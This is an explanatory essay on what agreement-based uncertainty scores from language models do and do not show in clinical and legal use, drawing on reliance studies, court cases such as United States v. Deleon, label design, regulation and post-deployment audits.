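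*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* tested a language model on patients in intensive care after a brain hemorrhage. About a quarter of the model's high-confidence predictions were wrong, and its average confidence was nearly the same for right predictions (about 74) as for wrong ones (about 73). The model was still less likely than either of two specialists to give a low-risk rating to a patient who went on to develop delayed cerebral ischemia, mainly because it gave fewer such ratings overall.

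### Ignoring good advice

Doctors can also rely on AI too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists each classified 24 sets of skin images as benign or malignant, then reconsidered after seeing an AI's advice. In 1,384 cases, the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right. The dermatologist switched to the right answer in only 139 of them, or 10%.

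The doctors were better at resisting bad advice than at accepting good advice. In the 569 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 487 times and switched 82 times. The net gain was 57 correct decisions out of about 5,350, or roughly one percentage point. Following the AI every time would have gained them 1,384 correct answers and lost them 569, raising their accuracy by about 15 points. The researchers controlled how often the AI was right, so this doesn't mean that blind trust would help in a clinic, but it does show that cautious experts can reject a lot of correct advice.

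Chanda's physicians adopted correct advice much more often, in 64% of the cases where they had been wrong. The citations may have helped, but the tasks were also very different. Dermatologists constantly judge by eye whether a skin lesion is malignant, and they may see less reason to defer to a machine on that than on a written question about treatment. In Küper's study, the more experienced doctors relied on the AI less.

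In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that giving radiologists AI predictions didn't improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own information, although a misleading shadow on the scan could cause both the radiologist and the AI to make a mistake.

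A reliable low uncertainty score could reduce under-reliance by showing doctors which advice deserves more weight. There is little evidence that it does, and warning people about uncertain advice seems easier than persuading them to use good advice. High confidence didn't clearly increase agreement among the breast-care clinicians, and the histogram made pharmacists less willing to accept correctly filled bottles.

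### Reviewing only the uncertain answers

A hospital might decide that a doctor should review only the answers with high uncertainty and let the rest go straight into use. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, the model's samples agreed on 720 right answers and 80 wrong ones. The other 200 answers were uncertain, and 120 of them were wrong. If the doctor has time to review all 200 and spots every error, those 120 wrong answers are caught, but the 80 wrong answers with low uncertainty still go into use.

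| Answers reviewed | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 200 chosen at random | 40 | 160 |
| The 200 uncertain ones | 120 | 80 |

The score triples the number of errors found for the same amount of work, which is a strong argument for using it in a hospital that could never review everything. But all 80 remaining errors are among the 800 answers that nobody reads, so one in ten of those answers is wrong.

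The comparison changes if doctors previously took a quick look at every answer and caught half of the errors, leaving 100. A doctor who reviews only the uncertain answers and catches 80% of their errors finds 96 and leaves 104. The hospital saves a lot of time but is no safer, and most of the remaining errors are in answers whose low uncertainty scores suggest they are safe.

Real scores can flag far fewer errors than this. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, GPT-4o answered 237 questions and stated its confidence in each answer. It got 71 wrong, but stated a confidence of at least 8 for 67 of those. Only five answers had lower confidence, and four of them were wrong. A reviewer who read just those five might think the score worked well, even though 67 of the other 232 answers (29%) were wrong. GPT-4o is an old model, and stated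 confidence isn't the same as agreement.

A model's agreement with itself can also hide cases in which doctors disagree. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave twelve models clinical decisions that had divided a panel of physicians. The typical division was about as uneven as 72 to 28. Asked ten times, each model gave the same answer at least nine times in a median of 82% of the cases. These answers aren't necessarily wrong, since the physicians disagreed about what was best. But a rule that sends only uncertain answers for review would let most of them through, and the patient's doctor wouldn't learn that many colleagues would have chosen differently.

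A hospital that reviews only uncertain answers also collects no information about the rest. Its records would show that 120 of the 200 reviewed answers were wrong, but would not include the 80 errors it missed. It could estimate how many it missed by having the doctor check a random sample of the low-uncertainty answers. A sample of 100 would contain about ten errors, which would put the error rate for the whole group between 5% and 18%.

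If the doctor can still review only 200 answers, making that check by replacing 100 of the uncertain answers with 100 of the others would reduce the expected number of errors found from 120 to 70. The hospital could spread the sample over several weeks to limit the loss, or have someone else check it.

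## Agreement as evidence in legal decisions

Lawyers and judges ask language models several kinds of question, each with its own test for a correct answer. A lawyer may ask for cases and statutes that support an argument. The answer is correct if those authorities exist, support the argument and are still good law. A lawyer may also ask what the rule is, or who would win. A statement of the rule is correct for a given court on a given date, and a prediction is correct if the court later rules that way. Some judges have also asked models for the ordinary meaning of a word, which often decides how an American court reads a statute or contract. That answer is correct if ordinary speakers would understand the word the same way.

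Ordinary meaning is the hardest case because it partly consists of agreement. If nearly all English speakers counted installing a trampoline as "landscaping", the word's ordinary meaning would include it. By contrast, sotorasib would still act on G12C even if every doctor believed that it acts on G12D. A consensus of speakers can therefore settle a question about meaning, but it is much less clear that a consensus among a language model's samples can.

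### Thirty definitions of "physically restrained"

Joseph Deleon pointed a gun at a cashier, took the money from the register and left, all within about a minute. Nothing in the record indicates that he touched the cashier. Federal sentencing guidelines raised a robbery's offense level by two if anyone "was physically restrained". In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit upheld the increase because its precedents required it, although all three judges thought those precedents had misread the phrase.

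One of the three, Judge Kevin Newsom, described a small experiment in a separate opinion. He knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained'?" He used the free versions and asked each model ten times, in a new chat each time.

The 30 answers varied in length, layout and examples. Newsom read them all and found a "common core", the idea that restraint requires tangible force, applied by bodily contact or by a device. Semantic entropy uses a program to do roughly the same grouping by meaning. He reasoned that very different answers would have suggested a lack of confidence, while a shared core made it more likely that the models had found the correct meaning. The core also matched what Judge Rosenbaum, who wrote the main opinion, had worked out from dictionary entries for the two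 separate words.

The answers vary slightly more than that summary suggests. Four of Claude's ten answers give blocking someone's path as an example, which requires neither contact nor a device. None of the 30 answers mentions a gun. Newsom acknowledged that he had asked only for a definition, whereas other researchers had asked models to apply the words to the facts. The agreement was therefore about a definition, which Newsom applied to the robbery himself.

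Models can be much less consistent when applying a definition than when giving one. In an earlier case, Newsom had asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" means and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, and it said yes. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) asked GPT-3.5 the same two questions and got a very similar definition followed by a no. They traced the difference to trivial word choices. If the definition ended its list of examples with "other features", the model was three times as likely to include the trampoline as to exclude it. Lee and Egbert reported on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy that they had asked ChatGPT the trampoline question 100 times and got 68 yeses, 18 noes and 14 answers of "could be". A score based only on the definitions would have missed this disagreement.

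### Samples and speakers

Newsom defends using repeated answers by imagining an ideal survey that asks every speaker of American English what a phrase means. He reasons that the answers would differ in their details but share a core, and that core would be the ordinary meaning. Models learn from an enormous range of writing, from novels to comment threads, so he thinks small variations in their answers may reflect the way people really talk. Engel and McAdams, in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, also argue that a distribution of replies is more useful than the single best one. They ran each prompt 100 times and compared the model's answers about what counts as a "vehicle" with a survey of more than 2,800 English speakers.

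*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) reports that proponents also hope models will approximate the majority's reading, make it harder for judges to choose whichever dictionary suits them, and cost very little. Few parties can pay for a survey, and a judge without one may have only dictionaries and intuition.

The main objection is that the samples all come from one model. Grimmelman and colleagues cite Lee and Egbert's observation that the variation resembles one person answering the same question repeatedly, not a population of different people. Suppose 70% of speakers would call the trampoline landscaping. A model that had learned this perfectly might still answer yes every time, because yes is the better answer. Another model might answer yes 70% of the time at temperature 1 but 84% at 0.5, even though speakers' views were the same. The share of samples can't be read as a share of speakers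 unless someone has compared the two, as Engel and McAdams did.

Unanimous answers can also leave out a minority's usage. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) recounts that when Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan", it described only the sled and omitted a regional sense. (In parts of the American South, a toboggan is a knitted hat.) The paper adds that training text may underrepresent people who seldom write online. Two neighbors in such a region might well mean the hat when they write "toboggan" in a contract.

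In *Extraordinary Meaning*, Miller (2025) proposes a use that depends less on the samples being representative. A judge would generate many answers and sort them to find aspects of the question that nobody had considered. The judge would still need other evidence to decide which reading is the ordinary one.

### Testing the models against people

The largest direct test comes from *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025). It used 138 invented insurance disputes that more than 1,300 American English speakers had already judged, with about 30 people per dispute. Fifteen models had to decide whether the policy covered the loss. The researchers worded each question in nine ways, for example by reversing "yes or no", adding a "not", or offering the answers as options A and B.

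Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same decision under all nine wordings. The models were better than that figure suggests, because some of the wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether the model disagrees that someone is *not* covered. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave the same decision under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. Most of the other models were much smaller, and none wrote out reasoning before answering. Current models would probably handle the negatives better.

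Three small models each gave the same decision in all 138 disputes when asked the plain yes-or-no question. Sampling them at temperature 0 would show no uncertainty, but their answers would contain no information about the disputes.

GPT-4 came closest to human opinion. With the plain question and a cut-off fitted to the human answers, its probabilities predicted the majority's view 83% of the time, whereas always answering "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. Its answers therefore gave some evidence of how people read the policies.

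Some of those misses came with high probabilities. In one dispute, a sculptor fills an upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". Only 17% of people thought the policy covered her, but GPT-4's probability for "covered" was 0.85 higher than for "not covered". If those were the only possible answers, "covered" would have a probability of 0.925, and ten samples would all agree 46% of the time.

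Sensitivity to wording causes a problem in court that hospitals seldom face, because each side wants a particular answer. In 133 of the 138 disputes, GPT-4 favored the policyholder under at least one of the nine wordings and the insurer under at least one other. Each side could have chosen a wording that favored it, and might then have reported that repeated samples agreed. Purushothama and colleagues call this "prompt shopping". They also describe a 2025 study by Choi that used 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal questions and again found that the answers depended heavily on the wording.

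The choice of model can matter just as much. Grimmelman and colleagues re-examined a Florida case about a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of the marriage up to the date when either spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the filing, and filed again years later. An older OpenAI model had favored the second filing by more than 100 to 1, and two legal scholars had presented this result as useful evidence of the contract's meaning. A later version favored the first filing by more than 2 to 1. When Grimmelman and colleagues asked the question as multiple choice, nearly every version of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 preferred option A, whichever filing it named. A judge who cross-checked one company's model against the other's would have found that they agreed, but only because both preferred option A.

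### Predicting a divided court

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested predictions on 500 federal appeals that judges had decided by two votes to one. A model summarised each case, changed the names and set out the best arguments for both sides. Three other models then picked the side that should win, 20 times per case at temperature 0.

| Model | Cases where the 20 answers were not unanimous | Answers matching the court |
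|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Claude was by far the most stable model, but it was hardly more accurate than chance. It gave the same answer all 20 times in 447 of the 500 cases. In each of the other 53, between 1 and 19 of its answers matched the court's decision. The published totals therefore imply that between 42% and 52% of its unanimous answers disagreed with the court.

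Calling those answers wrong is a little harsh, because one judge in each case also disagreed with the outcome, and the summaries deliberately gave both sides equal strength. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of opposite answers from the same model found no unsound legal analysis; the answers differed in how they weighed the arguments. For cases this close, unstable answers may be more informative than stable ones, since a lawyer who sees the answers change can tell that the case could go either way.

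Agreement between the models was no better a guide. Pairs of models gave the same answer 70% to 79% of the time, whereas independent answers with the same success rates would have matched only about half the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have been slanted toward one side, or that similar training made the models reason alike.

Models may also misjudge whether a text is ambiguous. Scher (2026), in *Beyond Words*, compared GPT-4 Turbo with the Ninth Circuit on eight cases and found that they disagreed in half of them about whether the text was ambiguous. Eight cases are too few to estimate a rate of disagreement, but a model that confidently picks one reading of an ambiguous clause would hide the question the court has to decide.

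The standard for a good prediction also depends on whether the lawyer wants to know what precedent requires or what a judge will do. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) reports an experiment in which precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy for a party did not. Professional judges in the same experiment showed the opposite pattern. A model could therefore apply precedent the same way every time and still mispredict a judge's ruling.

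### Right in one court and wrong in another

The law on Deleon's robbery depended on where and when a court passed sentence. In 2024 the federal appeals courts disagreed about whether pointing a gun at someone was, by itself, physical restraint. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2025) ended the disagreement by rewording the robbery guideline, which now requires that someone's movement be restricted "through physical contact or confinement".

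| Court and date | Does pointing a gun, without more, count as restraint in a robbery? |
|---|---|
| Second Circuit, 2024 | No |
| Eleventh Circuit, 2024 | Yes |
| Both, under the text in force since November 1, 2025 | No |

A model that always answers no would have perfect agreement in every row but be wrong in the second. A model that had learned the Deleon ruling and always answers yes would be wrong in the other two, because the Second Circuit read the old phrase more narrowly and the robbery guideline no longer contains it. The correct answer can also depend on which guideline applies, as well as the court and the date. The Commission left the words "physically restrained" in a separate guideline and told courts to draw no conclusions about that guideline from the change to the robbery guideline.

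Other stable errors follow the same pattern. Most American states let an injured person who was slightly at fault recover reduced damages, but Alabama generally allows no recovery. A model trained mostly on text about the majority rule might state that rule every time, even to a lawyer in Alabama. A model might also always answer that federal courts defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. That was the rule for forty years, and many opinions and textbooks state it, but the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024.

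Changing the question might reveal these errors, but taking more samples of the same question won't. A legal answer should stay the same when only the wording changes, and change when the lawyer names a state or date with a different rule. If a model gives the same rule for Alabama and New York where the two states' rules differ, its consistency is a warning sign.

### Invented citations and research tools

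Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings that contained material invented by AI. According to Vaquill (2026), a software vendor, the database listed 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

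These counts include only filings that a court noticed, so they don't measure how often models invent cases. More lawyers now use the tools, and judges and opponents have learned to look for fakes. Charlotin notes that the database doesn't cover all fake citations or all uses of AI in court.

To get an error rate, we need to test the tools themselves. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which found that leading legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. These tools base their answers on searches of a legal database, which reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them. The tools have probably changed since they were tested.

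Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, lists the database's categories of error as fabricated cases, real cases that are falsely quoted or misrepresented, and cases that a court has since overturned. An agreement score should detect some of these errors much better than others.

| Error | Would repeated answers differ? | A more direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Often, if the model makes up the details afresh | Look up the citation |
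| False quotation from a real case | Often, for the same reason | Search the opinion for the words |
| Real case, wrongly described | Only if the misreading varies | Read the opinion |
| Overruled case or repealed provision | Seldom | Check its later history |
| Rule from another jurisdiction | Seldom | Find a local authority |

The middle column is inferred from how the errors arise, not measured. Charlotin's database records what reached a court, not what the model would have answered if the lawyer had asked again. A research tool may also repeat errors more than a model without search does. If its search returns the same overruled case every time, all of its sampled answers will rely on that case.

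Agreement seems most useful for the errors that are also easiest to check directly. Ten matching answers can only suggest that a cited case exists, while a program can look up the citation and show that it doesn't. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, consider automating that check for courts. They and others have identified more than 1,000 filings with invented citations, from lawyers and from people representing themselves. Lawyers could still save time by using an agreement score to decide which statements to check first, as long as they also check whether the statements the answers agree on reflect current, local law.

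### What lawyers and judges do with the answers

No published experiment seems to have shown lawyers or judges an uncertainty score and measured how it changed their decisions. The nearest evidence on automation bias comes from the trials with doctors and pharmacists, but a lawyer can usually look up a cited case within minutes, while a doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right. The court decisions about invented cases show that some lawyers still skip that check. These decisions can't show how common this is, because filings that a lawyer checked and corrected never enter the database.

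Scher argues that a judge who consults a model may be receiving an improper ex parte communication, meaning one that the parties have no chance to answer. Newsom's opinion partly addresses this concern by printing all 30 answers, but the parties saw them only when the court published its decision.

His account is also a rare record of how a judge reacted to agreement and disagreement among samples. He consulted a second model so that he wouldn't accept ChatGPT's answer just because it matched what he already thought. He was worried when Claude then gave two slightly different answers. After 30 answers with a shared core, he took the agreement as a reason for confidence and the small differences as a sign that the models reflect ordinary speech. He still recommends models only as a supplement to dictionaries and other traditional tools. The models agreed with the dictionaries and with his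 own first impression, and precedent decided the appeal anyway, so we can't tell from his opinion whether unanimous samples would lead a judge to give up a different reading.

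## How to tell users what a score measures

Judge Newsom knew where his 30 matching answers came from because he had asked for them himself. A doctor or lawyer who sees "low uncertainty" beside an answer usually doesn't know what the score measures, and may well think someone has verified the answer. The organisation that deploys the tool can do a lot to prevent this misreading, because it chooses the words on the screen.

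Specialists can also overstate what a low uncertainty score shows. In *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) write that when sampled answers agree in meaning, the answer is "more trustworthy". The evidence supports this comparison. They then make a much stronger claim, that semantic entropy is "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". A gate decides what goes through unchecked, and this one would let through every error that the model repeats. Farquhar and colleagues claim only to detect "a subset of hallucinations", the arbitrary ones. Artsi and colleagues recommend other safeguards, including grounding answers in approved sources, which might catch some repeated errors. But the human review they propose is for low-confidence outputs, so reviewers would never see the errors that passed the gate.

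### Building a label

A hospital tool might answer doctors' questions about drug doses by asking a model each question ten times. Before launch, pharmacists might check its answers to 500 questions that doctors had asked.

| Ten samples | Answers | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All gave the same answer | 400 | 12 (3%) |
| At least one differed | 100 | 45 (45%) |

The score works well here. Doctors who double-checked only the 100 doubtful answers could catch 45 of the 57 errors. A good label should help them do this while making clear that the other 12 errors are among the answers they didn't check.

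An explanation of a score should start by naming the quantity measured. "The same answer in 10 of 10 tries" describes the measurement. "Confidence: 100%" is based on the same count but sounds like the probability that the answer is right. "High agreement" is also ambiguous, because a doctor might think it means that guidelines or colleagues agree.

The label next gives the error rate for answers with that score as a frequency, about 3 in 100. The overall error rate of 11% would be misleading because it is too high for the agreed answers and far too low for the others. The label should also include the counts, 12 errors in 400 answers, to show how much evidence there is. With a test of that size, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 5%. A hospital can write this line only if it has checked the model's answers against known correct ones. If it hasn't, it should state on the label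 that nobody has measured the error rate.

The rate also needs a description of the test cases, the model version and the date. Meyer and colleagues limit their conclusions to the model versions and dates they recorded. When they asked two models to rate the same fixed answers again with equivalent but differently worded prompts, 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a confidence threshold of 0.8. A tool that displays stated confidence would therefore need a new test whenever someone edits the prompt that asks for it.

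The label should also name the errors that the score cannot detect. In the same study, DeepSeek Flash got nine trivia questions wrong, and on four of them all three extra samples repeated the error. The same happened on two of the eight questions that Claude Sonnet 5 got wrong. These counts are tiny, but they show why "AI can make mistakes" is too vague a warning. A doctor needs to know which mistakes a model tends to repeat. Artsi and colleagues mention a likely example, the abbreviation "OD", which means "once daily" in Britain but "right eye" in North America. A model that always reads it as "right eye" could misread a British prescription in every sample.

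Last, the label should include the fact to check and where to look it up. Meyer and colleagues recommend using confidence to decide where to focus verification, not as a guarantee of truth, and these details make that advice easier to follow.

A poor label for the hospital's tool would be:

> ✓ Verified. Confidence: 100%. Ten independent AI checks found no uncertainty.

The 100% on the label means that all ten samples matched. In the test, 97% of such answers were right. The samples came from one model, so they are not independent checks, and nobody verified the answer. The label also gives a busy doctor no reason to look anything up.

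A better label would be:

> The model gave this answer in 10 of 10 tries, but nobody has checked it. In our test, about 3 in 100 answers like this were wrong (12 of 400), so the dose and units need to be checked in the hospital formulary before prescribing. For the test, our pharmacists checked 500 answers about adult doses from model version 4.2 in September 2026. We have not tested questions about children or pregnancy. Repeating a question cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time, such as an outdated dose or a misread abbreviation.

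The first three lines could appear beside every answer, with the rest behind a link. If a doctor asks about a child, the 3 in 100 figure doesn't apply, so the tool should replace the second line with a statement that the hospital hasn't tested such questions. When the tries disagree, the tool could show "6 of 10 tries" and add that 45 of 100 answers with any disagreement were wrong.

Nobody seems to have tested a label like this in a trial with doctors. The hospital could start by showing it to a few doctors and asking how likely the answer is to be wrong. If a doctor says the answer can't be wrong because the tool checked it ten times, the label is misleading.

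### Words or numbers

A tool could use phrases such as "I'm fairly sure" instead of a number. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues measured the gap between a model's confidence in its answers and people's confidence in them. People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. When the researchers chose explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, the gap narrowed for all three models. People also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though their estimates of accuracy were still generally worse than the models' own.

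Wording can help, but phrases that match a model's confidence also convey that confidence when it is misplaced. If a model always answers, incorrectly, that sotorasib acts on G12D, the matching phrase is "I'm sure", and the reader is worse off than with no phrase. Choosing the phrase according to the measured error rate would be safer.

Translation is another difficulty. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three models answer exam questions in five languages and add a phrase expressing confidence. When GPT-4o used a strong phrase, such as "I am 100% sure", it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. The two smaller Llama models were wrong far more often.

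The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three language pairs: English with French, German or Japanese. Each person saw 60 hard geography questions, half in each language, and each question came with only the opening of the model's reply, such as "I think it's...". For each question, they chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer themselves.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
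|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on a strong phrase | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o was wrong when it used one | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Both, multiplied | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

The last row estimates how often someone would rely on a wrong answer that came with a strong phrase. It combines error rates on exam questions with behaviour on geography questions, so nobody observed this rate. The differences in reliance are better supported, since the same people judged both languages in a pair.

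GPT-4o hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers and only about 4% of its English ones, but Japanese speakers were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, presumably because hedging is so common in Japanese that it is a weaker warning. A hospital that translates "probably correct" word for word may therefore change how much its doctors trust the answer.

A frequency such as "3 in 100" should keep its meaning better in translation, although this study didn't test that. But Meyer and colleagues warn that people may overtrust a precise number. "97.0% accurate" would suggest far more precision than a test with 12 errors can support. A rounded frequency with its counts, followed by a plain instruction, seems the best choice for the dosing tool on this evidence, but neither study shows that numbers work better than words.

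### Every answer, or only the doubtful ones

The hospital could also leave most answers unmarked and show a warning only when the samples disagree. There is a good case for this. The breast-imaging study by Rezaeian and colleagues suggests that low confidence affects doctors more than high confidence does, and doctors will probably stop reading a "10 of 10" line if four answers in five carry it.

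One objection to putting warnings on some answers is that people may assume the others are safe. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported a similar problem with news, which they named the implied truth effect. When some false headlines carried warnings, people judged the false headlines without warnings to be more accurate than they did when no headlines carried warnings. Readers couldn't tell whether an unmarked headline had passed a check or had never been checked. In a second experiment, the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, which removed the ambiguity, and the effect disappeared.

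For the dosing tool, some of this extra trust would be justified. Of all 500 answers, 11% were wrong, compared with only 3% of the 400 without a warning. A doctor who knows how the warnings work should therefore trust an unmarked answer more than before, but should not treat the 3% error rate as zero.

The remedy from the news experiment doesn't carry over directly, because agreement alone doesn't make an answer verified. But the hospital could use the word "verified" only for answers that a pharmacist has checked. Doctors would then see that the other answers lack that mark, even those with high agreement.

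Leaving an answer unmarked also affects how much people trust it. Rathi and colleagues report that people rely on plain answers, such as "The answer is...", even more than on answers that express strong confidence. Their participants saw plain answers mixed with hedged ones, much as doctors would see unmarked answers among marked ones. But no group saw only plain answers, so the hedges may not have caused the extra trust.

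A reasonable compromise would be to show a short line in ordinary type on every answer and a prominent warning on the doubtful ones. The tool should avoid green ticks, which users can easily read as approval.

### Before or after the user decides

A tool can show its answer and score immediately, or wait until the doctor has made a diagnosis. Waiting ensures that the doctor forms an independent opinion, which they can then compare with the tool's answer. But it takes longer, and a doctor who has committed to a diagnosis may defend it against good advice.

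The trials with doctors don't show which effect is larger, because neither study had a group that saw the advice before answering. Küper's dermatologists and Chanda's physicians all answered first and could change their answers after seeing the advice. The dermatologists seldom switched to a correct answer, but the physicians often did.

Whether a doctor should answer before or after seeing the tool's answer probably depends on the question. If the doctor has to make a diagnosis anyway, recording it first takes little extra time. If the doctor is asking for a dose because they don't know it, making them guess first would waste time, so the tool should show the answer at once, together with the formulary entry.

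### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on accuracy claims and automation bias for high-risk systems, but they don't apply yet because a July 2026 regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them.

| High-risk system | Articles 13 to 15 apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for uses listed in the Act, such as credit assessment | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products already subject to EU safety law | August 2, 2028 |

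Medical devices are in the second group, according to the National Law Review. Systems already on the market before these dates generally escape the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. (Those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

In the European Commission's current online text of the EU AI Act, *Article 13* will require instructions that state the system's tested accuracy, the metrics used and any foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy. Where applicable, the instructions must also help the deployer, such as a hospital, interpret the output. *Article 14* will require that the people overseeing the system can remain aware of automation bias and override the output. *Article 15* will also require makers to declare accuracy levels and metrics. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* reproduces an explanatory passage that encourages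 makers to keep this information "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements".

None of these passages mentions uncertainty scores. A maker might try to comply by publishing one overall accuracy figure, such as 89% for the dosing tool. That figure would hardly help a hospital interpret "10 of 10", so the duty to explain the output arguably covers the score. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough either, since wrong advice misled even the AI-trained physicians in Qazi's study.

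Article 4 of the EU AI Act, which already applies, requires organisations that provide or deploy AI to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who use it, though they don't have to guarantee any particular level. Teaching doctors what "10 of 10 tries" means would be an obvious measure for the hospital.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on clinical decision support software twice in January 2026. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that a January 6 version replaced the 2022 guidance. Another version replaced it on January 29. The guidance covers which software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. The law sets four conditions for this exclusion, one of which is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

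Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the latest version, contains the agency's advice on meeting that condition. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developer validated the software, including any patient groups for which its performance is untested or highly variable. It also recommends showing missing data and other unknowns about the individual patient. To avoid overloading clinicians, it suggests putting the information most relevant to the decision first and making the rest available on request. This advice isn't binding, but the four conditions are part of the statute.

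An agreement score can't meet the review condition by itself, because it shows how often the model repeated a dose but not the basis for that dose. A link to the formulary entry would provide the basis. Even with a link, the condition may not be met for urgent decisions, because the FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the basis.

### A claim of less than 1 error in 100,000

Ordinary laws against misleading advertising already apply to accuracy claims, and Texas has used one against a medical AI company. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general's investigation found that the company's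 metrics were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety.

Holland & Knight (2024) reports that Pieces agreed to make clear and conspicuous disclosures about such metrics, in a settlement the firm calls the first of its kind. Pieces paid nothing. *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* (Fierce Healthcare) reports that the company denied breaking the law or misstating its hallucination rate. The settlement therefore doesn't establish the true error rate or set a precedent. But companies elsewhere could face the same kind of claim, because many other states have similar consumer protection laws, as *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (Orrick, 2024) notes.

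A rate that low is hard to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 summary in 100,000 contains a severe hallucination, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. The rate also depends on what counts as "severe". A company could lower its advertised rate by narrowing that definition, without preventing any errors. A label that gives an error rate should therefore define an error and state how many cases were checked. For the dosing tool, the pharmacists might count an answer as wrong if the drug, dose, unit or frequency differs from the formulary.

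Pieces advertised an error rate, not an agreement score. A vendor that called ten matching samples "verified" would be making a different claim, but it could mislead customers in much the same way.

### Auditing the answers that look safe

The label's error rate describes the tool as it was in September. Artsi and colleagues note that new model versions and filters appear every few weeks, and conclude that validating a tool once is not enough. If the hospital reviews only the doubtful answers, it won't notice a rise in errors among the agreed ones.

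Suppose the dosing tool answers 5,000 questions a month, and all ten samples agree on 4,000 of them. If 3% of those 4,000 answers are wrong, that is about 120 errors a month, none of which triggers a warning. Each month, a pharmacist checks 100 of the 4,000, chosen at random, which takes about a working day at five minutes per answer. The check will find about three errors in a typical month, and the hospital decides to investigate if it finds seven or more in any month.

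| True error rate among agreed answers | Wrong answers per month | Chance that a month's audit finds seven or more errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (no change) | 120 | 3% |
| 6% | 240 | 39% |
| 9% | 360 | 81% |

The audit would probably detect a tripling of the error rate within a month, but it would often miss a doubling for two or three months. Combining the results from several months, or checking more answers right after an update, would reveal smaller changes. The hospital has to weigh the pharmacist's time against the 120 extra wrong answers a month that a doubling would cause.

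The pharmacist should look up each dose before seeing the tool's answer. Otherwise, automation bias could affect the audit too, and a plausible wrong dose might get past both the doctor and the pharmacist. The sample should also be random, because if the hospital relied on doctors to report errors, it would mostly hear about the ones they had noticed, and doctors can easily miss a confident wrong answer.

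A consistent error is fairly easy to fix once an auditor has found it. If the model always gives the same outdated dose for a drug, the hospital can block that answer or supply the current formulary entry whenever someone asks about the drug. An error that appears in only some answers is harder to isolate, though the agreement score will often flag it.

An update also gives a hospital an easy way to look for consistent errors. Artsi and colleagues describe shadow deployments, in which a hospital runs a new version alongside the old one and records its answers without showing them to anyone. If the old version gives 5 mg in all ten samples and the new one gives 10 mg in all ten, at least one of them is wrong (unless both doses are acceptable). Neither version's agreement score would reveal this, so a pharmacist should first check the questions where the versions disagree this way. Only the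 random audit could find errors that both versions share.

If an audit finds seven or more errors, the hospital should remove the "3 in 100" from the label until it has tested the tool again. The first line, "10 of 10 tries", would still be accurate, but doctors would no longer have a reliable figure for how often such answers are wrong.
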